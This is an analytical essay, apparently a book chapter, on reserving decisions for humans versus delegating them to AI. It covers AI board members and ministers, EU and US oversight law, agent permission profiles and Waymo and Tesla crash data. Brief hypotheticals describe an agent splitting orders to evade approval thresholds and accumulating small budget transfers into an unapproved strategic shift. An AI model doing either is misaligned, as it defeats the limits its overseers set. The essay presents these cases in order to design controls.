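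Most military commitments are much weaker than the rules for directors. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to reading a report afterwards.

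On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Geneva agreement does not yet reserve any decisions for people.

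The law is therefore strictest about who may run a company and least strict about who may order an attack, although the moral arguments support the opposite order. One explanation is that a state can enforce company law against its own companies, whereas a rule about weapons needs rival states to agree, and each may worry that the other will cheat. Compliance would also be hard to check, since an inspector who saw a general approve a strike could not tell how closely the general had examined the machine's advice.

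### SKAI and the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Kazakhstan has tried putting an AI system on a company's board, which Delaware forbids. On 2 October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented a system called SKAI to the country's president as a "digital independent member" of its board of directors, with voting rights. The fund controls much of the country's oil, gas, uranium, railway and electricity business. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, inside a closed system on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan, and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, said that technology and people were "starting to make decisions together".

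SKAI's first meeting covered the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI presented figures showing that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% on the same period a year earlier, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. It also forecast that purchases for the year would be well above plan, partly because of a deal for locomotives. An analyst without a seat on the board could have done everything the report describes SKAI doing. Zhakupov later said that SKAI "voted on all the items", according to Birchall. The government's report mentions no votes, so it is unclear what the items were, how SKAI voted, or whether it disagreed with anyone.

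Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator says SKAI's appointment breaches national law. SKAI nevertheless kept its seat as a pilot. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a 2026 listing document for the national railway, lists it as an "additional member" of the board, alongside the prime minister, the fund's chief executive and four independent directors. If the six people split evenly, SKAI's vote would decide the matter, provided it was legally valid. Even then, SKAI could not set the fund's strategy, because the government, as sole shareholder, approves the development strategy and appoints and removes the board.

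On 1 December 2026 President Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency", gave his government a month to propose reforms and appointed a new chief executive, as Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. Investigators had detained Zhakupov in November on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, but no evidence connects SKAI with that case. Tokayev's orders emphasise digitalisation and the adoption of AI, according to the newspaper Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*. That might favour SKAI, but it is unknown whether SKAI will keep its seat on the board. Birchall reported that it was still a member, but that was three weeks before Tokayev's announcement.

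### Diella, a minister without decisions

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find public services on an Albanian government website. On 11 September that year the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would join his cabinet and manage and award all public tenders. The appeal, according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025), was that software cannot take a bribe or give in to a threat. A week later Diella told parliament by video that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

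There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a tender. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still a chatbot, and an IT expert interviewed for the article knew of no evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. By then Diella was best known for a lawsuit by the actor Anila Bisha, who is seeking €1 million in damages. She says she licensed her face and voice for the website's assistant for a year and never agreed to play a minister. The government says the claim has no basis.

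Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August, the agency's director and deputy director faced charges, but prosecutors had indicted nobody. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the criminal group.

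The government's plans for Diella seem to depend on the audience. 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reported that Rama told a forum in Paris in November 2026 that Albania was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI. About a week later, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*, the government launched a centralised purchasing system, which Diella presented in a video message. The government said then that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. In the speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Diella would collect bidders' records from more than 40 public registers. He also said that Diella would supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, but was still being prepared for this work. If that happens, officials will make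 the decisions and Diella will monitor them, the reverse of the usual human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which people monitor a machine.

Both sides of the argument can use this case. Even if no one can bribe an AI system, someone could bribe the people who write its instructions, choose its data and run its servers. A person must therefore remain answerable for the tenders, whatever Diella does. On the other hand, people decided the tenders that were allegedly rigged, and reserving these decisions for officials also leaves them able to take bribes.

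### When the reserved decision is a formality

A rule that a person must decide guarantees only that the person has formal authority. A human director who adopts every recommendation from an AI system satisfies Delaware's rule, and a general who approves every target it proposes might satisfy the understanding reached in Shenzhen. Reserving a decision for people could even do harm by making outsiders believe that somebody is checking the AI's advice.

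Defenders of requiring a person's signature reply that it preserves that person's right to refuse. A director who has approved a hundred plans without reading them can still stop the next one, which a director who had given up the vote could not do without first winning it back. The requirement also identifies someone to question afterwards. This is a fair defence, but it does little for the 400 workers who were supposed to get a human judgement.

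A better reply, which makes the view more credible, is to reserve fewer decisions and examine each more carefully. Suppose a board meets for 48 hours a year. If it reserves 200 decisions, it has about 14 minutes for each, barely enough to read a summary. If it reserves ten, it has almost five hours for each and can hear from people who disagree. But it would have to give up the other 190, some of them important.

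Some decisions come too fast to be reserved for people. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that people are "simply not quick enough" to control events such as algorithmic trading. People can still decide in advance whether to switch such a system on, what it may do and when it must stop. But whoever activates a missile defence system authorises a type of response without knowing which missiles it will meet, which leaves much of the judgement to the machine.

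### The price of keeping a worse decider

The hardest objection is that people sometimes decide worse than machines, and others pay for it. If people err with probability h and an AI system with probability a, then keeping people in charge of N decisions costs

N(h − a)L

where L is the average loss from an error. Suppose, as an invented example, that an ambulance service makes 100,000 urgent dispatch decisions a year. Dispatchers send too little help in 3% of cases and an AI system would do so in 2%. If one such error in fifty costs a life, keeping the dispatchers costs 20 lives a year. For the manufacturer the loss is in money. If its committee picks projects that return 8% a year and the system would pick projects that return 9%, the committee costs it €1 million a year on a budget of €100 million.

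One answer is that societies already accept worse results for the sake of a proper procedure. Courts in many countries exclude some true evidence because the police obtained it illegally, and guilty people go free as a result. A defendant might reasonably want a human judge on similar grounds, even one who makes slightly more mistakes than an AI would. But someone having a heart attack is very unlikely to accept a higher risk of death so that a human can choose the ambulance. The answer works only where human judgement is part of what the person is owed.

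Another answer is to let people decide with the system's advice, but this prevents the extra deaths only if they overrule it wisely. Suppose the dispatchers overrule the system 3,000 times a year, correcting an error in 1,200 of those cases and introducing one in the other 1,800. Total errors would rise from the system's 2,000 to 2,600, which is fewer than the 3,000 the dispatchers would make alone, but 12 more people would die each year than if the system decided. If the dispatchers never overruled it, there would be no extra deaths, but their role in the decision would be a formality.

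The objection also depends on measurements of h and a. These are feasible for ambulances and cars, but nobody has comparable figures for strategic plans. The €1 million that the manufacturer's committee supposedly wastes is therefore a guess, and the committee might actually be saving money. The loss from reserving decisions for people is clearest in driving, where hardly anyone is owed a human judgement about a lane change, and least certain in strategy, where a board that keeps the decision may lose nothing.

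## The view that AI may decide under human supervision

Supporters of supervision hold that an AI system may make almost any decision, however serious, as long as somebody can step in. In the invented example, the ambulance service loses lives if its dispatchers keep every decision. Supporters would let the AI system send the ambulances while a dispatcher watches and can redirect them, or would have a dispatcher approve only the unusual cases. The service would then get most of the system's speed and accuracy, and a responsible person could still stop or reverse an error.

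Stepping in helps only if the supervisor picks the right cases. Suppose the system gets a share a of its decisions wrong. The supervisor corrects a share c of those errors but also spoils a share f of the good decisions. The error rate under supervision is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)f

which is lower than a only if f is less than ac/(1 − a). The dispatchers who overruled the system 3,000 times corrected 60% of its errors and still made the results worse, because they spoiled 1.8% of its good decisions and the break-even point was 1.2%. If the system erred only once in a thousand decisions, the break-even point would fall to 0.06%. Supervisors of very good systems therefore have to be very selective, and people disagree about how often real supervisors manage it.

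### What a supervisor needs

To intervene well, a supervisor needs information, time, competence, the power to override the system, and no penalty for using that power. Which of these is scarcest depends on the task. A driver who supervises a self-steering car can see the road but has little time. At 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres a second, so a driver who takes three seconds to look up and understand the danger has travelled more than 80 metres. A finance director who supervises a planning system may have weeks to intervene, but she may have no information showing that the forecast is wrong.

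The number of systems per supervisor also matters. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can direct effectively. They argue that organisations must find out how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. If each agent raises six questions a day and each question takes ten minutes, a supervisor with eight agents spends eight hours a day on questions and has no time to look for problems that the agents have not raised.

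A supervisor's competence and formal power may not be enough if she is reluctant to object. Aviation researchers use the term "authority gradient" for a gap in experience or status that stops people from speaking up. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents may be too deferential to challenge a bad instruction. A junior analyst supervising a system that usually outperforms her might hesitate for the same reason.

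Employers can also punish good supervision without meaning to. Suppose halting a purchasing system for a morning costs €5,000 in delayed orders, and the supervisor sees a 5% chance of a fault that would cost €200,000. The company should want her to halt it, since the expected loss from carrying on is €10,000. But if her bonus depends on the number of orders placed, she loses money whenever she intervenes, and in 19 cases out of 20 she will seem to have halted the system for no reason.

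### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns most of these needs into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 14* (European Commission) requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A robotaxi's safe state might be stopped at the roadside. If a system is halted halfway through moving a budget, someone has to have defined the safe state beforehand, for example by blocking new transfers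 while signed orders go ahead.

*Article 26* (European Commission) requires the deployer to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or expressly protects a supervisor who halts the system unnecessarily, though "necessary support" might cover both.

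A company that breaches these duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two. When the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually enforces these duties. It can add daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

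Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a month earlier the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

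Even then, the two articles will cover neither driving nor most strategic planning. The Act leaves cars almost entirely to separate EU vehicle law. Annex III does not list capital budgeting, so it would not cover the manufacturer's planning system unless the company also used the system for a listed purpose, such as deciding which employees to dismiss.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it relies on the affected person to request human review. Article 22 gives people the right to refuse solely automated decisions. If a contract or explicit consent overrides that right, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not specify who should intervene. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only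 if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, so Article 22 still covers decisions that receive only a token signature.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out another way of avoiding it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority over the loan.

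Breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and people can claim compensation for harm. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The AI regulation of July 2026 did not make that change.

A check that depends on complaints misses anyone who does not complain. If one rejected borrower in fifty asks for a review, nobody looks again at the other 98% of rejections. The check also misses errors in borrowers' favour, since few of them will contest a loan they should not have received.

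### Rules for US federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14, but it has rules for its own agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate. It replaced a Biden administration memo. Both memos set minimum practices for managing risk. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the two memos to the same decade of advocacy.

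The current memo calls AI high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. Each agency chooses its own supervisors but must train them to interpret the system's output and act on it. The agency must also monitor the system, build in a fail-safe where feasible, collect feedback, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memo does not require a person to approve every action, and gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm.

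An agency that does not follow these practices must safely stop using the system. The memo sets no fines and creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a breach could not sue on the memo alone. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The memo exempts small pilots, intelligence agencies and national security systems.

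Agencies have a lot of discretion in interpreting the phrase "principal basis." FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued guidance on this in August 2026. Under the guidance, AI that helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. OPM argues that the official's own review then justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that such a tool can heavily influence who gets a job without the agency having to apply the safeguards.

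His objection is serious, because the required testing and training help make an official's review independent. Under OPM's reading, an agency can avoid those requirements by stating that its officials review the output properly. The analysts in the Anthropic trial would probably also have said that they reviewed the output properly.

In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, argued that the government no longer has the staff to keep a person in the loop. He would let AI agents do the work and report back, but with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted to keep people in the loop. Rojas's proposal still counts as supervision, but most of the protection would come from limits the agency sets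 beforehand.

### Putting the limits in writing

A company whose agents fall outside these laws has to write its own limits. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes a format for this called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single record of what an agent may do, in which contexts, under what conditions, and under whose oversight. Each profile applies to a particular use of the agent, so the same agent might have more freedom when buying stationery than when buying steel. When several agents work together, the profile treats them as one system. Otherwise, ten agents with a limit of €10,000 each could together spend €100,000 on something none of them could buy alone.

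For the manufacturer's purchasing agent, the profile might cap spending at €2 million a day. It would permit tools such as the supplier catalogue and the ordering system, but not payroll, and set a threshold above which a person must approve an order. If 4% of the agent's 5,000 daily orders exceed a €10,000 threshold and each takes ten minutes to review, the company needs more than four full-time reviewers. Raising the threshold until only 1% of orders exceed it cuts this to about one, but more spending goes unreviewed.

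Spending thresholds can also lead an agent to split orders. It might turn a €30,000 order into four smaller ones simply because small orders go through faster. The company can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total of all orders to the same supplier over a week. It should also enforce its limits outside the agent where it can, since a payment limit set at the bank still applies if the agent misreads its instructions.

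Escalation rules specify when the agent should stop and ask, whom it should ask, and what it should do if nobody answers. The agent should treat silence as a refusal if the company cannot cancel the purchase. Fixed rules will miss some strange requests, such as a €9,000 order of solvent for a workshop that closed last week. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking critically. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to query. This matters more when agents pass tasks along a chain, because each one may forward a misunderstanding without questioning it.

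Logs let a supervisor reconstruct a decision, provided they show which data the agent used, what it did and who approved it. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for the electric pump plant, because the company cannot test its forecast until the fourth year. A company should keep a planning log until it knows how the plan turned out.

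Finally, a permission should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. It should also expire when the vendor updates the model, because the company has not tested the new version. In Duet, a profile should widen as an agent proves reliable and narrow if it misbehaves.

Written limits are better at containing bad decisions than at preventing them. Duet's main examples are Mona and Luna, AI agents that the start-up Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match its own menu, and Luna had trouble setting prices to suit demand. Duet attributes these failures partly to unclear boundaries and a lack of oversight. A spending cap would have made Mona's order cheaper, but the café would still have received the wrong supplies.

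### How closely to supervise

An organisation cannot watch every decision equally closely, so it needs a way to rank them. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from the research centre MIT CISR, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. A decision has low ambiguity when the data clearly determine the answer, and high risk when a mistake would be damaging and hard to reverse. The briefing's examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents.

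| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Grouping customers for a marketing campaign | Watch for unusual patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's phone plan | Set firm limits and handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Drafting ideas for a campaign | Monitor the work and choose what to use |
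| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | Define the problem, decide and review the results |

Under the matrix, high stakes alone do not rule out delegation. One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, a rule that is strict but easy to check. They used it to decide which customer requests an agent could handle alone, and introduced each agent to a small group of customers first. Every agent also has a named business owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciled the company's accounts.

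MIT CISR based the matrix on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies. The matrix shows how managers think about these choices, but the briefing includes no test of whether companies that use it make fewer mistakes. Managers may also disagree about where a decision belongs in the matrix, and someone who wants to automate a decision has an incentive to call it routine.

Tomašev and colleagues use a longer list of task characteristics. Two of them, reversibility and verifiability, are especially useful for deciding how much supervision a task needs. A person can discard an email that an agent has drafted but can't undo the sending of one. A computer can easily check a mathematical proof, but open-ended research needs either a trusted delegate or expensive human review. Strategic plans are hard to verify and often hard to reverse, so they need a lot of supervision, and its cost may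 cancel out the savings from using an agent. For example, an agent that costs €20,000 a year and needs an €80,000 expert to supervise it is more expensive than an analyst who does the same work for €90,000.

### An agent that may move 2% of a budget

Suppose the manufacturer's board divides its €100 million capital budget among projects and lets an AI agent reallocate 2% of it, or €2 million, each quarter. The finance director supervises the agent. Its profile might contain these permissions:

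| Permission | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent may do alone | Move up to €2 million a quarter between approved projects; pause spending that the company can restart without a penalty |
| The finance director must approve | Move more than €2 million in a quarter; sign a contract that commits money beyond the quarter |
| The agent may never do | Start or cancel a project; close a plant; change its own limits; delete its logs; give another agent powers that it lacks |

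These rules limit each transfer but not how much the transfers can add up to over several years. Suppose the board originally gave €40 million to hydraulic pumps and €30 million to electric ones. The agent forecasts better returns on electric pumps, so it moves €2 million from hydraulic to electric pumps every quarter. Each year's budget starts from the previous year's final split. After three years, hydraulic pumps get €16 million and electric pumps €54 million. The finance director has received twelve reports, each showing a transfer within the limit, but the board has never voted to move away from hydraulic pumps.

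Small transfers do not always add up in this way. If an agent makes n transfers of size m in the same direction, the total shift is nm, but if the direction of each transfer is random, the typical shift is only about m√n. Over twelve quarters, that is €24 million compared with about €7 million. Both patterns can satisfy the same limit on the size of each transfer.

The company can also miss the problem when using the matrix if it classifies each transfer separately, because one transfer of €2 million is fairly low-risk but the twelve together amount to a strategic decision. MIT CISR noticed a similar change at One NZ, where marketing teams first had agents draft content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. The briefing treats this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions.

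One fix is to limit the total shift since the board last voted. With a limit of €5 million, the agent that always favours electric pumps would need the board's permission in the third quarter. An agent that moved €2 million in a random direction each quarter would need it in only one year out of four, on average. The starting point must stay the same until the board votes for a new one. If it reset every January, the agent could still move €15 million in three years without the board's permission.

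Two smaller gaps remain. The 2% limit applies to the whole budget, so a single transfer could take half the money from a €4 million research project. A second limit, such as 10% of any one project per year, would prevent that. The agent could also recommend a €1 million deposit on machinery that is useless unless the company builds a €60 million plant. The finance director might approve it as a small contract, and the board would later have to build the plant or lose the deposit. The profile should count the full cost of any project that a contract depends on, so that the board would decide on this deposit.

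The agent also influences its supervisor through its forecasts. Trumpler and colleagues point out that organisations can delegate assessing a situation as well as acting on it, and that people then have to validate the agent's interpretation. If the agent decides which projects count as late or unprofitable, a finance director who relies on its figures can check whether a transfer is small enough, but not whether it makes sense. Someone else should test a sample of the forecasts, including those for projects whose money was moved to others.

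When the agent reaches the €5 million limit, it should show the board the total shift and ask whether the company wants to reduce its hydraulic business. Asking only for approval of one more €2 million transfer would hide that choice. Asking early also matters, because after three years the board could move the money back, but some of the hydraulic engineers would probably have left.

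## The view that authority should follow a proven record

Some people think authority over a decision should go to whoever makes it better, whether a human or an AI system. They hold that a system should gain authority over a task as its results in that task justify it, and lose authority if its results get worse. They consider a supervisor useful while there is little evidence of how well the system performs, but argue that once it clearly outperforms humans, leaving the decision to humans also harms people.

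The people robotaxis would have saved are hard to identify. Reporters find out the name of a pedestrian killed by a robotaxi, but nobody blames the decision to keep human drivers when one of them kills someone a robotaxi would have avoided. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that "we have expected autonomous vehicles (AVs) to be flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants people to judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video".

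### Waymo's record on city streets

The best evidence for this view comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages imply these totals:

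| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges account for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but not for mistakes in the estimate for human drivers. The comparison counts every crash in which a driverless Waymo hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the Waymo was parked in a valid parking space.

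Waymo's cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. There were 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury against an expected 169. Even a car that brakes well can do little to avoid being hit by a distracted driver behind it.

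Waymo's own staff did this analysis and wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind it. The first, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

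The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a famous brand. Of the incidents that met or might have met this test, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (with a 95% range of 60% to 75% for the reduction). The researchers still relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions the companies wrote.

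### How much depends on the benchmark

The two analyses differ sharply for some cities, including San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, based on 25 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The gap is even wider in Austin, where Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate there 3% higher than for human drivers, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

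Much of the disagreement about San Francisco comes from different estimates of how often human drivers crash. Waymo's estimate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS researchers made neither adjustment and averaged over the whole urban area, including the suburbs. Instead, they excluded minor crashes from Waymo's count.

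Both methods are defensible, and both support the case for Waymo. Even the least favourable combination, which compares Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark of 1.27, puts Waymo 47% below human drivers. But a 47% reduction and a 90% reduction could justify quite different amounts of authority.

People also disagree about which humans to compare the cars with. An average across all drivers includes those who are drunk, speeding or texting. A city deciding whether to replace its bus drivers would want to know how the system compares with sober professionals. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "careful and competent" drivers as its standard. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a range of crash types. The average is the right benchmark for judging what happens when robotaxis replace the driving that people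 actually do.

### What the crash rate leaves out

Waymo earned its record under restricted conditions. The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' dependence on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record therefore supports giving Waymo authority over similar city streets, but it is much weaker evidence for giving it authority over snowy mountain roads.

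Remote staff also advise Waymo's cars, so the crash rate measures the cars and the staff together. This matters when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said the cars' requests for remote staff to confirm what to do had piled up.

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. Empty miles also expose other people to risk on journeys that a private car would not make. If half the miles are empty, an 82% reduction per mile becomes 64% per mile travelled with a passenger, compared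 with someone who drives straight to their destination. The comparison with a human taxi driver is more favourable to Waymo, because taxis also drive empty.

Some failures do not appear in the rate because nobody gets hurt. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses stopped for children at least 19 times. Some of these incidents came after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem, and in December it recalled about 3,000 cars to update the software again. San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 cases in 2023 in which robotaxis from Waymo and its then rival Cruise got in its way. If a robotaxi delays a fire engine and someone dies in the fire as a result, that person is not counted as a crash victim.

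These cases show a weakness of the view, which is that a record covers only what somebody chose to measure, and developers have most reason to improve what is measured. Waymo's supporters can fairly answer that human drivers pass school buses and block fire engines too. A fair comparison would need to count these incidents for both Waymo and human drivers, and no public record does so nationally.

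A fleet that runs one program can also repeat an error quickly. Waymo issued its first recall after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023. Both had incorrectly predicted how the truck would move while being towed. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same unusual mistake. However, a software update can correct every car in the fleet, and there is no equivalent way to correct every human driver.

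Single cases can mislead in the other direction. Teoh and colleagues note that federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Electrek reports Waymo's claim that a human driver would probably have hit the child at about twice the speed. If that is true, the crash is evidence of good driving, but the claim is supported only by Waymo's own modeling.

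### Tesla's shorter record

Waymo's results do not show that driverless cars in general are safe. Tesla's robotaxis use cameras without the laser sensors that Waymo relies on, and their public record is shorter and harder to interpret.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. It calculated that average drivers would have had between 1.6 and four crashes over the same 800,000 miles, depending on the benchmark. That comparison is probably too harsh, because Tesla has to report minor collisions that a human driver might not. But the monitors probably prevented some crashes, which would make the software look safer than it is.

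Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July its head of AI said the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This is weak evidence of safety even if "notable" has a strict meaning. At the rates Waymo estimates for human drivers in Austin, people would have had about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and 0.06 serious ones. An average human driver would therefore have had a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

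The later figures are worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 crashes of driverless Teslas in federal reports through September, 15 of them in August and September. The 24 crashes occurred over nearly two million miles, or about 12 per million. The IIHS sample contains about seven per million for driverless Waymos before the researchers removed minor crashes. Reporting rules changed between the two periods, and the Tesla mileage is an estimate, so the gap is only suggestive.

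Motorhead also found five crashes in which a remote worker was driving the Tesla, and none among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. The crashes may reflect problems with remote driving more than with Tesla's software, but if a car needs a remote driver to get out of trouble, its record does not yet justify giving it authority over those situations.

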